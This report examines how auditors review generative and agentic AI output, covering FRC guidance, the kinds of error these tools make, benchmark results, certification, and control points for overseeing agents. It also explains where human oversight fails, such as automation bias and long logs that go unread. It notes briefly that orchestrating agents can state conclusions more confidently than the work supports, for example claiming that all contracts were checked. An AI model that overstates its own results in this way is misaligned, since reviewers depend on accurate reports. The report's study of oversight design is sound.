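# Human review of generative AI outputs in external audit and its effect on audit quality

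## External audit, its layers of review and its use of generative AI

An external audit is an independent examination of an organisation's financial statements that ends in a published opinion. Management prepares the statements, which consist of the balance sheet, the income statement, the cash flow statement and explanatory notes. Investors and lenders rely on these figures but usually cannot check them, and managers often have reasons to make them look better than they are. An outside accounting firm therefore tests the figures and tells readers whether the statements give a fair picture under the applicable accounting rules. Four firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC (the Big Four), audit most of the world's large listed companies.

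Audit firms now use generative AI to summarise documents, read contracts and draft records of auditors' work. In a few trials, they have also used it to carry out most of the steps of an audit. They rely on their staff to review its output.

### What an auditor promises

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) sets auditing standards in the UK and regulates auditors. Under its *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 200* (2022), the purpose of an audit is to raise users' confidence in the financial statements. The auditor does this by obtaining reasonable assurance that the statements as a whole are free of material misstatement, whether caused by fraud or error.

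Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence. Auditors test samples, assess management's estimates and read documents that other people supply, so most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

A misstatement is a difference between what the financial statements report and what the accounting rules require. It can be in an item's amount, classification, presentation or disclosure. It is material if, alone or together with others, it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who use the statements. For a company that earns £50 million a year, an overstatement of £10,000 would rarely be material, and one of £10 million almost certainly would be. Size is only part of the test, because a missing note about a large lawsuit can be material even when every number is right.

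Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives a clean opinion (one without reservations) on statements that are materially misstated. It depends partly on how likely the statements are to contain a material misstatement before the audit, which the auditor can assess but not change. It also depends on detection risk, the chance that the auditor's procedures miss a material misstatement. When a misstatement is more likely, the auditor has to reduce detection risk with more or better testing. AI tools mainly affect detection risk, and they can lower or raise it. Software that reads every contract may find misstatements that a sample would have missed, but an unnoticed software error can hide a misstatement that a person would have found.

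Audit quality is the extent to which an audit meets auditing standards and finds and reports material misstatements. Nobody can observe it directly, because a careful audit and a careless one end in the same clean opinion if the financial statements were sound to begin with. Regulators and researchers therefore rely on indirect signs, such as what inspectors find in audit files or how often companies later have to correct statements that had passed an audit.

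### How a workpaper moves up the team

Auditors record each audit procedure, its evidence and its conclusion in a workpaper. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Under its standard *AS 1000* (2024), workpapers are also the basis for reviewing the work. The partner and other reviewers judge an audit mostly by reading them.

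For example, an auditor may want to know whether a software company recorded the income from its several hundred customer contracts in the right year. A junior staff member, perhaps a year or two out of university, reads a sample of the contracts and notes the terms in each that affect the accounting (start date, cancellation rights, bonuses, refunds). The junior then compares these terms with the company's records and writes in the revenue workpaper whether they support the recorded figure.

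The senior, who runs the work from day to day, is the first to review it. The senior is supposed to check that the junior did the planned test on the right sample, that the figures agree with the documents and that the conclusion follows. A good senior also opens some of the contracts. The senior sends questions back to the junior as review notes, and the workpaper moves on once the junior has answered them.

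The manager, who oversees the whole audit and often several audits at once, reviews the work next. The manager checks whether the revenue work, taken together, addresses the risks the team identified when planning the audit. This includes checking whether the workpaper is consistent with others, such as the one on unpaid customer invoices, and whether the team has properly settled the difficult accounting questions.

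The engagement partner leads the audit and takes responsibility for the opinion. Under AS 1000, the partner must determine that the significant judgements and conclusions behind the opinion are appropriate and supported by sufficient evidence. *Supervision of the Audit Engagement*, a practitioners' guide to the US rules, notes that other team members may help the partner supervise, which is what the senior and the manager do. The partner may read little more than a summary of a routine revenue test, but for a disputed contract worth a tenth of the year's sales, the partner will probably read the whole workpaper and perhaps the contract too.

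In audits of listed companies, an engagement quality reviewer also evaluates the team's most significant judgements, and the conclusions drawn from them, before the firm issues its opinion. The reviewer is an experienced auditor, usually another partner, who has taken no part in the audit. The reviewer talks to the engagement partner and reads selected workpapers but does not repeat the testing.

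Titles differ between firms, and on a small audit one person may fill two of these roles. In general, though, more senior reviewers ask broader questions and look at fewer of the original documents. Suppose the junior misreads a clause in a contract and writes that customers cannot cancel. The senior may catch the mistake by opening the contract. The manager probably will not, unless something elsewhere in the file looks odd, and the partner is even less likely to. The upper layers are there to catch poor judgement and gaps in the work, and they depend heavily on whoever read the contract to get the facts right.

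### Where an AI tool enters the chain

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), written for the central teams that develop these tools inside audit firms, defines generative AI systems as those that produce content in response to prompts, using patterns learned from large training datasets. In an audit, the FRC takes this to mean large language models, which take in and generate text, and systems that combine these models with other software.

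Agentic AI systems can carry out several tasks toward a goal with some degree of autonomy. A language model typically proposes each next step and carries out some of the steps itself. An ordinary generative tool might summarise one contract when an auditor asks it to. An agentic tool given the goal "test whether revenue is in the right year" might fetch the contracts, extract the terms, compare them with the ledger and draft a conclusion, without a person instructing it at each step.

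The FRC defines a human in the loop as a person who "directs, authorises or reviews" the system's actions or outputs while it is running. With a non-agentic tool, a person prompts each action and reviews the result as appropriate. With an agentic one, the person may set the goal, supply information and then look only at certain control points. The definition is broad enough to cover both an auditor who checks every extracted term against the contract and one who types the request and approves the answer after a glance. An outsider who knows that a firm keeps a human in the loop therefore still knows very little about how much checking goes on.

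If the team in the revenue example uses a generative AI tool, the tool reads the sampled contracts, lists the terms, makes the comparison and drafts the workpaper. The junior reads the draft, corrects it and sends it to the senior. The junior is then the first reviewer instead of the preparer, and the senior is the second reviewer of a text that no colleague wrote, although the documented chain still has the same names in the same order.

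Having juniors review AI drafts instead of preparing workpapers themselves raises two concerns. First, finding what is wrong or missing in a fluent draft is a different job from writing one, and firms have traditionally given it to people with several years' experience, who learned it partly by preparing workpapers. Second, the evidence may go unread. Previously, at least one person had read each sampled contract. If the junior now reads only the tool's draft, possibly nobody has, and a senior who sees a complete workpaper with the junior's name on it may not realise this. *Use of technology in audits* (2025), from the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR), whose members come from 56 jurisdictions, encouraged firms to identify where they had used generative AI in critical areas of an audit, so that senior staff would know what to review more closely.

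How far the junior's role changes depends on how the firm designs the procedure. In one hypothetical example from the FRC guidance, a tool splits a company's board minutes into indexed passages, summarises each meeting, searches all the meetings together for common themes and produces a summary with citations. The auditor still reads the minutes, and uses the summary to decide where to concentrate. In another, a tool scores every revenue contract for signs of accounting risk, and the auditors test those that score above a threshold. There the junior goes on opening contracts and preparing the test. What the tool has decided is which contracts to open, and nobody reviews those decisions one by one. (Under ordinary sampling most contracts also go unread, so the comparison is less lopsided than it may sound.)

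### What firms use the tools for

Two years ago, audit firms used generative AI mainly for administration and research, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024). The regulator's staff had spoken to the US members of the global audit networks and to several other firms that each audited more than 100 companies. Employees at these firms used generative AI to draft memos and presentations or to search their firm's own accounting and auditing guidance. Some firms banned it from audit procedures over concerns about data privacy and unreliable output. Several said that their review policies had not changed. Under those policies, whoever used a tool remained responsible for the work, and supervisors should review it as diligently as any other. The outreach was limited and relied on the firms' descriptions of themselves, but inspectors reported similar findings. In March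 2025, IFIAR reported that most of its members' inspections had found minimal use of AI in audits of public companies.

The firms had also told the PCAOB's staff what they might do later, including comparing the amounts in the financial statements with the amounts the team had audited. A version of this was in use by the second half of 2025. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international auditing standards, held eight roundtables with 243 auditors, regulators, investors and others. Its *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026) lists current tools for financial statement tie-outs (tracing each figure in the statements back to its support), detecting anomalies, detailed testing of transactions and finding the right part of a firm's methodology. Participants expected agentic systems eventually to run audits from end to end under human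 oversight.

Regulators' accounts from 2026 agree that adoption is moving fast. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes firms taking up generative and agentic tools "at pace". According to IFIAR's 2026 report, as summarised in the South African Accounting Academy's *IFIAR* (2026), firms are increasingly building data analytics, AI and automation into their audit workflows, and over-reliance on the outputs is one of the new risks. IFIAR (2026) cautions that the report rests on information shared with it and is not a comprehensive assessment. Both this report and the IAASB's list also group generative AI with other technology. Software has been flagging unusual transactions for years without language models, so neither source shows how much of the activity is new.

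In April 2026, EY announced that it was building a system of multiple AI agents into the platform that its 130,000 audit and assurance staff use on 160,000 engagements (EY, 2026). EY said the system would bring AI into every phase of the audit at once and support all audit activities by 2028. These figures measure the platform's reach, but not how often auditors use the agents or how heavily they rely on the results.

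Executives speaking to the PCAOB's investor advisory group the same month were more restrained. According to CFO Brew's *How AI is reshaping the audit*, Will Bible of Deloitte said AI sped up the early steps, such as gathering data, doing research and moving figures from a stack of invoices into a spreadsheet. He did not think the tools could yet evaluate anomalies, and said auditors still had to review the output. Shawn Panson of PwC stressed how quickly the tools were changing, saying that those that could read only PDF files six months earlier could now handle 30 types of data and match information between two sets of records. The PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, conceded that "the firms are ahead of us".

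Among audit firms, KPMG has publicly gone furthest in using generative AI. The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026) reports that the firm used more than 100 agents to audit a company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized UK-listed companies, alongside a conventional audit. The agents gathered, analysed and documented data, and drafted conclusions. Staff set the agents' objectives, gave them background on the company, checked their work periodically and challenged their conclusions. A partner then signed off the experimental audit. KPMG did not rely on any of this work for its actual audit opinion. Its head of UK audit, Cath Burnet, said the agents had gone deeper than the regular team in several cases. In one area, a person had to step in after an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents.

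That failure came to light in a trial that involved two partners and a director and ran alongside a full conventional audit. KPMG plans to extend the project to as many as 20 larger audits and hopes eventually to offer AI-based audits to clients. Reviewers would then presumably have no second audit to compare against. The Irish Times cites a survey by the Centre for Public Interest Audit, a research group for large audit firms, in which 23 per cent of audit committee chairs, who appoint auditors, had only "limited" confidence in AI.

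Hardly anyone in the profession proposes removing people from the process, and participants in the IAASB roundtables called human-in-the-loop oversight non-negotiable. This agreement does not settle whether reviewers will catch enough of the tools' errors to maintain audit quality. They need not catch all of them, because an audit offers only reasonable assurance and other procedures may catch some of the errors they miss.

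## How AI outputs go wrong in audit work

How many errors a reviewer catches depends partly on how visible they are. Some faults in an AI draft are obvious once the reviewer opens the source document, but others leave no trace in the draft. Reviewers need a different kind of check for each of the five types of fault the FRC identifies in language models: hallucinations, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies.

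### Five kinds of deficient output

A hallucination is information that the model has made up. Suppose the tool in the revenue example lists a 90-day cancellation right under clause 14.3 of a customer contract, but the contract has no clause 14.3. A reviewer who opens the contract will discover this within a minute. If the draft gives no clause number, the check takes longer because the reviewer has to search the whole contract to confirm that the right isn't there. Reading the draft alone is unlikely to reveal the error, since an invented clause usually resembles a real one.

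Omissions are harder to notice because there is nothing on the page to question. Say a manufacturer's board minutes for March record that a former distributor has sued the company for £8 million. The tool's summary of the year's meetings covers the new factory, the dividend and two appointments, but leaves out the lawsuit. Every sentence in the summary is true and every citation leads to a real passage, so a reviewer who checks only the citations will find nothing wrong. To find the omission, the reviewer has to read the minutes or learn of the lawsuit from another source, such as the company's lawyers or an unusual rise in legal costs.

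A distortion includes the information but changes its meaning or emphasis. For example, the minutes might record that the company expects to breach a condition of its bank loan in the autumn and has asked the bank for a waiver, while the summary mentions only that the directors discussed the company's banking arrangements. A working citation can give false comfort here, because a reviewer who confirms only that the passage exists and concerns the loan will accept the summary. To notice the problem, the reviewer has to read the passage and consider whether the summary leaves the same impression.

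Faulty reasoning can survive a check of the output against its source documents. A tool may extract every term of a three-year contract for hosted software correctly, then conclude that the company can record the whole fee on signing. The customer is paying for three years of access, so the company should spread the income over three years. Because the facts in the draft match the documents, only someone who knows the revenue rules will notice the error. In *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on bookkeeping tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 that was supposed to stay restricted because it mistook a programme director's report, which authorised nothing, for a donor's written authorisation.

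Some inconsistencies are easier to spot than others. If a draft's table shows 12 contracts with refund rights and its conclusion mentions 14, a careful reader can notice the mismatch without opening another document. But a tool may also rate a clause as high-risk in one contract and the same wording as low-risk in another. Reviewers can find this only by comparing the two contracts, which will not happen if two juniors review one each. Running the task again, perhaps with another model, can reveal unstable answers, but answers that match can still be wrong. In one task set by Benchek and colleagues, models from Anthropic and OpenAI both gave the floor area of a single new lease as the total for the whole organisation.

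### Errors that start outside the model

An AI tool may follow the auditor's instructions exactly and still produce something unusable. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor asks a tool to evaluate a company's controls (internal checks, such as a second signature on large payments) one at a time and then combine the results. The auditor does not ask it to look for weaknesses that the controls share. If several controls rely on the same employee, the tool could rate each as well designed and overrate the system as a whole. Instructions can also be too vague. A tool told only to summarise a complex document may shorten every part by about the same amount and lose detail in the few pages that matter to the audit. In some systems, the firm's central team writes the prompts. This should make them better on average, but a flaw in one prompt can affect every audit that uses the tool.

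Supporting documents can also cause errors in a tool's output. The FRC describes an auditor who uploads last year's memo about a company as background, although parts of it are no longer accurate. The tool emphasises the wrong things and omits important considerations. To catch this, the reviewer has to know what has changed at the company, because the output agrees with the memo and comparing the two would not reveal the problem.

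Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) lists dropped rows, transposed digits and missing minus signs as typical errors when a language model converts several pages of bank statements into a data file. A missing minus sign turns a £40,000 payment into a receipt and puts the total out by £80,000, which someone who recalculates the closing balance will notice. Transposed digits in an invoice number do not affect any total, so recalculation will not reveal them, and they may lead the auditor to the wrong invoice.

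Small errors can also grow as components pass work to one another. The FRC calls this amplification risk and distinguishes it from two related problems. Information can become distorted through repeated processing even when each component works properly, as may happen with a summary of several summaries. Components can also interpret the same content differently, for instance if one passes on figures in thousands of pounds and the next treats them as pounds.

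In the FRC's hypothetical contract-scoring tool, a small error can keep the auditor from ever opening a contract. If the step that extracts the terms misses a refund clause, the contract's score comes out slightly too low, which may be enough to put it below the threshold for review.

AccountingBench, a 2025 benchmark from the research company Penrose, measured how errors built up as models kept a real software company's books for a year. Public Accountant reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 per cent of a human accountant's after the first month, but later diverged by more than 15 per cent, or about half a million dollars. Some models had recorded transactions before fully interpreting the source data, then had difficulty correcting them and eventually stopped attempting to.

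### Where agentic tools fail

An agentic tool usually has one language model, which the FRC calls the orchestrator, that directs the rest. It interprets the goal, may design the work programme, combines the results and determines what to redo. For example, the goal might be to "test whether revenue is in the right year".

An AI agent may interpret the goal too narrowly. When checking that revenue is recorded in the right year, for example, it may look only for next year's sales recorded early and miss sales from this year that the company held back. Misreading of this general kind is common. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tested 20 AI agents on building financial spreadsheets and traced 44 per cent of the attempts with wrong final figures to misread instructions. Some agents, for example, paid staff a full month's salary twice a month. Claude and GPT agents made far fewer technical errors than the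 others but misread instructions no less often. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. That is one commentator's impression, but it fits the spreadsheet results.

An agent that correctly identifies the goal of a test can still design the wrong test. To check whether a company left any sales out of its accounts, for example, the agent might draw a sample from the sales ledger. Unrecorded sales are not in the ledger, so the sample cannot include them, however carefully the agent carries out the remaining steps. The final workpaper will look tidy and show no exceptions. To catch the error, a reviewer has to look at the plan and know why an auditor would start with delivery records instead.

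When the orchestrator combines results, it may invent a conclusion and attribute it to another component, or state a conclusion too confidently. For example, if the extraction step could read only 34 of 40 contracts, the orchestrator might still write that all 40 support the recorded revenue. Benchek and colleagues observed a milder version in 7 of the 74 failures they classified, in which a model worked something out correctly and then dropped or contradicted it later in the task. A reviewer needs the intermediate results as well as the finished document to catch either problem.

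The last failure point is iteration. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so on long tasks the system compresses earlier work into summaries. The FRC warns that the goal can drift in the process. An instruction to test sales and credit notes for two weeks on either side of the year end might shrink to "test year-end sales", and the agent would then stop requesting credit notes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement acknowledges that each compression could lose details, such as why an earlier fix had failed. The company's coding tool, Codex, now lets the model keep notes and search its earlier work. This should reduce drift, but OpenAI introduced it as an experimental feature for programmers, and an audit firm's platform may not have an equivalent.

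### Measured error rates

The available tests mostly evaluate general-purpose models on accounting exercises. They do not measure how an audit firm's own tools perform on live audits, and the results depend heavily on the task.

ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, describes a small trial on audit work in *Testing Gen AI platforms* (2025). A technical manager there gave the chatbots Copilot, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 the accounts of a fictional luxury retailer and asked them to analyse the figures, identify the risks of material misstatement and set materiality. None of them rounded all the year-on-year percentage changes correctly, and Copilot got three wrong.

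The errors of judgement were more serious. Auditing standards tell auditors to presume a risk of fraud in revenue, and Copilot did not list revenue as a risk area at all. It also based materiality on revenue, which it called stable, although the retailer's revenue had fallen. Claude used profit before tax. One chatbot set performance materiality, the lower threshold that auditors apply when testing, at 75 per cent of overall materiality, a figure suited to low-risk companies. It cited the lack of any significant history of misstatements, on which it had no information, and overlooked a new finance director and high turnover among finance staff. (ICAEW's article attributes both this figure and a more cautious 60 per cent to Claude, so it is unclear which model made the mistake.)

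The trial used one prompt about one invented company, so it cannot give an error rate, and its models are now more than a year old. It is more useful as a collection of errors that a polished report can contain. Other 2025 tests had larger samples. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, already old by then, were good at noticing when financial statements disagreed with the underlying transactions, but much worse at identifying the type of error and therefore at correcting it. The accounting software company Digits tested 19 models on 17,792 real transactions from small businesses. According to Public Accountant, none put more than 70 per cent in the right category, but Digits sells a system that it says does better.

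The July 2026 bookkeeping test by Benchek and colleagues used stronger models and longer tasks. Accounting experts wrote 160 tasks set in ten fictional companies, and the criteria for marking them. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4 per cent of the criteria on average. Each model tried each task eight times, and no model got more than 2.6 per cent of the tasks fully right on all eight attempts. These numbers exaggerate how often models fail at ordinary bookkeeping, because the designers picked companies whose tasks three earlier models had done badly. The test also didn't include any auditing tasks.

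The types of error the models made probably carry over to audit better than their scores do. The researchers classified 74 failures from the three best models, and none involved using a tool incorrectly. Faulty reasoning accounted for 59 to 79 per cent of each model's failures. The models usually found the right documents and then misapplied them. If audit tools behave the same way, opening the cited source will expose fewer of their errors, and reviewers will need to rely more on their own technical knowledge.

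Models sometimes miss a document. In one practice task, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had to check how a law firm had recorded costs paid on behalf of clients. It reported that the ledger and the accounts agreed, both at zero, and pointed out a $2,950 labelling error. But it missed $23,500 of fees that the firm had wrongly treated as an expense, which was the error the task was about. The model had found the relevant bills but had not opened the addendum on cost recovery that determined how to treat them. It also wrongly took the zero balance as evidence that nothing needed correcting, when the balance was zero because the costs were in the wrong account. A reviewer would have seen figures that agreed and a minor finding that made the work look careful.

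Two other benchmarks from 2026 come closer to an auditor's checking work. In *Herculean*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked agents to verify 67 figures in US companies' machine-readable filings. For each, the agent had to find the reported amount and recalculate it from its components. The best of 30 combinations of model and agent software got 54.73 per cent right, and most failures were calculation errors. With the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, accuracy ranged from 15.92 to 46.77 per cent depending on the agent software, so the model in an audit tool is a fairly poor guide to how well the tool works. The test did not include the strongest models of autumn 2026.

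In *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) gave models the financial statements of 43 large US companies, some with one figure altered. In nine of 14 complete runs, the model flagged at least 95 per cent of the error-free statements. Panda links this partly to the prompt, which listed simple sums to check. Real subtotals often include items that the statements do not show separately, so the visible lines need not add up. In one run, the model flagged every altered statement and none of the error-free ones, but some altered figures were easy to spot because they had decimals in statements otherwise given in whole millions. With the figures rounded normally, the same model caught 79 per cent of the altered statements.

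### How far the FRC's account of model limits still holds

The FRC attributes the five deficiencies to four limitations of language models: they lack true understanding, depend on their training data, and have finite capacity and a finite context window. It published this list in March 2026, and parts of it are now out of date.

A model can produce coherent text with unsound logic. This still holds as a warning to reviewers, although it now looks too pessimistic as a general verdict on what models can do, given that OpenAI announced two new results about gaps between prime numbers alongside GPT-6 Astra. Skill at mathematics evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will recognise what counts as a donor's authorisation.

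The FRC notes that the dependence on training data matters less once a tool can retrieve documents. It still matters when the answer is not in the documents, or when a model quotes an accounting standard from memory. In those cases, it is important that the model admits when it does not know. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, tests models on factual questions in several professional fields. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right, gives 15 wrong answers and declines the other 15 has a rate of 50 per cent, although only 15 per cent of its responses are false.

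By this measure, Google's models have improved a lot. Gemini 3 Pro guessed on 88 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* (November 2025). In autumn 2026, the rate was 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's models guess far more often. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September, down from 92 per cent for its predecessor. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate in November was 59 per cent, but the testers had removed some of the easier questions in October, so the rise may not be real.

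Hallucination rates from different tests are not comparable. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra was 4.2 per cent when the launch page first appeared and 2 per cent a few hours later. An audit firm that chose a model based on either figure, without checking what it measured, could find far more errors than it expected.

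Finite capacity remains a practical problem with long documents. Surge AI's GDP.pdf test uses 100 professional documents with 4,592 pages of text, tables, charts, footnotes and exclusions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, met every marking criterion on 33.2 per cent of the tasks. Meeting every criterion is a strict standard, but contracts and board minutes are similar material, and a missed exclusion can change what a contract means. Newer models do better on some related work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gave correct answers on all five attempts to 62.5 per cent of a set of questions about real spreadsheets and reports. Of the FRC's four limitations, the finite context window has probably changed most, because systems can now store notes outside the window and search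 them later.

### Correct output, wrongly used

Auditors can also misunderstand or misuse output that is correct. In the FRC's example, a tool correctly checks whether contracts contain leases and summarises the relevant sections. An auditor mistakes the results for summaries of the whole contracts, and so does not look for other obligations that might require the company to record a provision (a liability of uncertain amount or timing). An auditor may also record a risk-assessment tool's output as the team's conclusion when it was only meant to inform the team's judgement. A team using the contract-scoring tool may assume that it has no responsibility for contracts below the threshold, but while testing the selected contracts it must stay alert for signs that the others carry more risk than expected.

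Reviewers cannot find any of these mistakes by comparing the output with its source, because the two agree. The auditor erred in what they did next or decided not to do. To notice the error, a reviewer needs to know what the tool covers and which procedures the team skipped because of it, and a senior who has never used the tool may not know either.

Sometimes the mistake is in the firm's methodology. An AI procedure can cover every contract a company has, but it may give weaker evidence about each one than a person's detailed test of a sample. The FRC notes that it may be impossible to compare the strength of the two kinds of evidence numerically, so firms have to use judgement. If a firm overrates the AI procedure, teams that follow its instructions exactly will do too little other work, and a reviewer who checks their files against those instructions won't detect the problem.

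## How human review is designed as a control

No single check will catch every fault in an AI tool's output. A reviewer can open the cited sources and still miss what the tool left out, or know accounting well and still miss a flaw in the firm's methodology. In its March 2026 guidance, the FRC therefore treats human review as one of four safeguards. How much review a tool needs depends on how well the other three work.

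### Four safeguards and the trade-offs between them

Tool design covers what is built into the software before any auditor uses it. Developers can split a task into smaller steps, make the model cite a source for each statement, send calculations to conventional software and have a second model critique the first one's draft. Certification is the firm's process for testing and approving a tool for a stated use. Staff education and governance cover training auditors and setting rules on when and how they may use the tool. Human review and oversight happen during the audit, when a person examines what the tool has produced or is about to do.

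Together these should give the firm what the FRC calls "appropriate confidence" in the quality of an output. The FRC does not quantify this, so the firm has to judge how much confidence it needs based on how auditors will use the output. A rough translation of a press article requires less confidence than a test that supplies evidence about the revenue figure.

A firm can justify using less of one safeguard by using more of another. If a tool has performed consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it, the firm may accept a lighter review. If auditors write their own prompts, the central team cannot test those prompts in advance, so its tests are less reliable for predicting the outputs and reviewers may have to do more. The FRC suggests that every tool may need something from each of the four categories, but it lets the firm decide how much of each to use.

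A firm may even choose a tool that it knows will make more mistakes. The FRC reasons that an audit exists to reduce audit risk to an acceptably low level. If an AI procedure would reduce that risk much more than the alternatives when it works, the firm can accept a higher chance of deficient output, as long as expected audit risk is still lower. For example, having a tool read all 2,000 of a company's contracts and misread a few may well be better than having the team read 30 of them carefully.

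The argument is sound, but to apply it, a firm has to estimate how often the tool fails and how many of those failures its staff will catch. The FRC explains at some length how to investigate the tool's failures, but it gives no figures for the share that people catch and no method for estimating it.

### What certification can establish

The FRC assumes that a firm certifies a tool for a particular use. A tool certified to summarise board minutes would not be certified to summarise leases unless the firm had defined the use broadly enough to include both and tested it for both.

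Certifiers can inspect the inputs and internal logic of most software, but usually not those of a language model, because the developer may not share its training data and the firm cannot read the model's reasoning as it would read program code. Certification therefore relies more on testing the outputs. The FRC suggests testing ordinary cases, unusual cases, a wide variety of others (since it is hard to predict where a model will do badly) and cases aimed at known weaknesses such as overconfidence. Much of the assessment is qualitative, so it helps if the testers agree on criteria beforehand.

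A firm can certify a tool that makes some errors. How many it tolerates, and how serious they can be, depends partly on how thoroughly people will review the output later. The firm also decides how thorough that review should be based partly on the errors it finds in testing. This makes sense as long as someone considers both decisions together. Otherwise, certifiers may accept errors because they expect reviewers to catch them, while reviewers may check less carefully because the tool has been certified.

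The FRC also lists reasons to certify an approved tool again, including a model update that materially changes performance, a materially different use, observed problems, new standards and the passage of time. It suggests that firms monitor quality and patterns of failure once a tool is in use.

Older evidence suggests that firms have been better at approving tools than at monitoring and recertifying them. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest UK audit firms certified automated tools, using information that the firms supplied in 2024. All six tested whether tools worked as intended and gave reliable outputs. Only two explicitly recorded a tool's limitations in their certification templates, although others covered these in training. The firms generally relied on each tool's owner to notice when it needed recertifying, and only one set a minimum frequency, which was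 every three years. Firms that monitored tools mostly counted how many teams used them, typically to manage software licences. None formally measured the tools' effect on audit quality.

Generative AI was largely outside that review, because the firms were then using it mainly for chatbots and similar aids. They told the FRC that their existing processes might not address the extra risks of AI and that they planned changes, which some will have made by now. But relying on a tool's owner to spot changes to it would matter more for language models than for older audit software, since a developer may release several versions of a model in a year.

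Before fully approving a tool, a firm can release it to a few teams, which often also carry out the usual procedures in full. The firm can then compare the tool's answer with an independent one. KPMG did this on a larger scale in its experimental audit, and The Irish Times reports that PwC has run several parallel audits of its own.

### Reviewing a finished output

The FRC uses "review" to mean the examination of a tool's final output. The reviewer must be competent to spot the deficiencies the output might contain. Audit and accounting knowledge is enough for some tools, and familiarity with the relevant part of the audit helps. Other tools need a specialist reviewer. A generalist could check that a tool had copied the terms of a complicated derivative correctly, but might not know whether the derivative's valuation made sense.

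This requirement fits awkwardly with how firms usually divide work. Firms give routine document work to junior staff, who know little about the company when they first join the team. The FRC does not say how senior a reviewer should be, but in its board-minutes example the firm's guidance suggests a member of the audit team with an appropriate understanding of the company. This may rule out the person who would previously have read the minutes.

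The reviewer should check whether the output suits its intended use, is complete, accurate and internally consistent, and fits what the reviewer knows about the company. Checking completeness adds the most work, because the reviewer has to know what the output should contain. Comparing the output with the reviewer's own knowledge can expose errors even when the output matches the documents, such as when a summary relies on an outdated memo from last year.

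For some outputs, the FRC suggests that the reviewer form an independent view and compare all or part of the output with it. For example, the auditor may read the source to review a summary, or work out the risks of material misstatement to review a list of them. The FRC does not say whether the reviewer should do this before or after seeing the output, but the order probably matters. An auditor who has already listed the risks can quickly see which of them the tool omitted. Omissions are harder to notice after reading the tool's list first, because a well-written list of plausible risks can seem complete.

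Forming a view before seeing the AI output makes most sense where the likely fault is an omission or a poor judgement. It would add little when a tool has traced figures in the financial statements back to their support, because a reviewer can check each match directly. It is also a lot of work, since an auditor reviewing a list of risks this way does much of the original task again.

The FRC warns repeatedly about automation bias, the tendency to favour a system's output over one's own checking. One reason it gives for a firm to set stricter rules on a tool's use is that reviewers may not reliably identify the tool's errors. The firm might then limit the tool to a few tasks, require prompts from a tested library or specify exactly what the review must include. However, a firm would need to test its reviewers as well as its software to know whether they miss such errors, and the guidance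 describes only how to test the software.

### Overseeing an agentic tool

Agentic tools take many steps before they produce a final output, and some of their errors are much easier to see during those steps. The FRC uses "oversight" for what a person does while such a tool is running. At set control points, the person may examine intermediate results, authorise the tool to continue or to take a particular action, or choose what it does next. The firm might place a control point when a certain result is ready, before the tool takes an action that needs permission, or after a given amount of time or activity.

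An agent that looks for unrecorded sales by sampling the sales ledger cannot find them, because they are not in the ledger. An experienced auditor who sees the plan before the agent starts could reject it in a minute. Once the agent has matched 60 ledger entries to 60 invoices and written a clean conclusion, the same auditor is reviewing a large amount of correct work on the wrong question. A control point after the planning step would be more useful than a second look at the finished workpaper, and it would avoid having to redo the work that followed from the bad plan.

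Firms cannot add control points everywhere, because each one interrupts the tool and takes up someone's time, and a person who has approved 40 harmless steps may approve the next without much thought. The FRC suggests choosing the points based on where the tool is most likely to fail, which certification may show, and how much an unnoticed failure could damage the audit.

Human oversight can also introduce errors. The FRC counts a person's decisions at control points among the inputs that can make an output deficient. An auditor who misunderstands the task, lacks technical knowledge or defers too readily to the tool may misdirect it. A poor decision at a control point affects everything the tool does afterwards, whereas a poor reviewer in an ordinary review usually just fails to correct an existing error.

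KPMG's experiment suggests what records an overseer might have. According to The Irish Times, Cath Burnet of KPMG said that the firm's system provided "full visibility and full traceability", recording the agents' interactions with documents down to individual characters and timestamps. Such a log lets an auditor trace a doubtful conclusion back to its source. But nobody is likely to read the complete log of more than 100 agents, so a recorded error could go unnoticed if the resulting conclusion does not look doubtful.

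### Board minutes: the auditor still reads everything

The FRC illustrates its framework with two hypothetical tools, and firms were already using AI for similar work when it published them. Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025) reported that Deloitte was using AI to review board minutes and analyse complex contracts.

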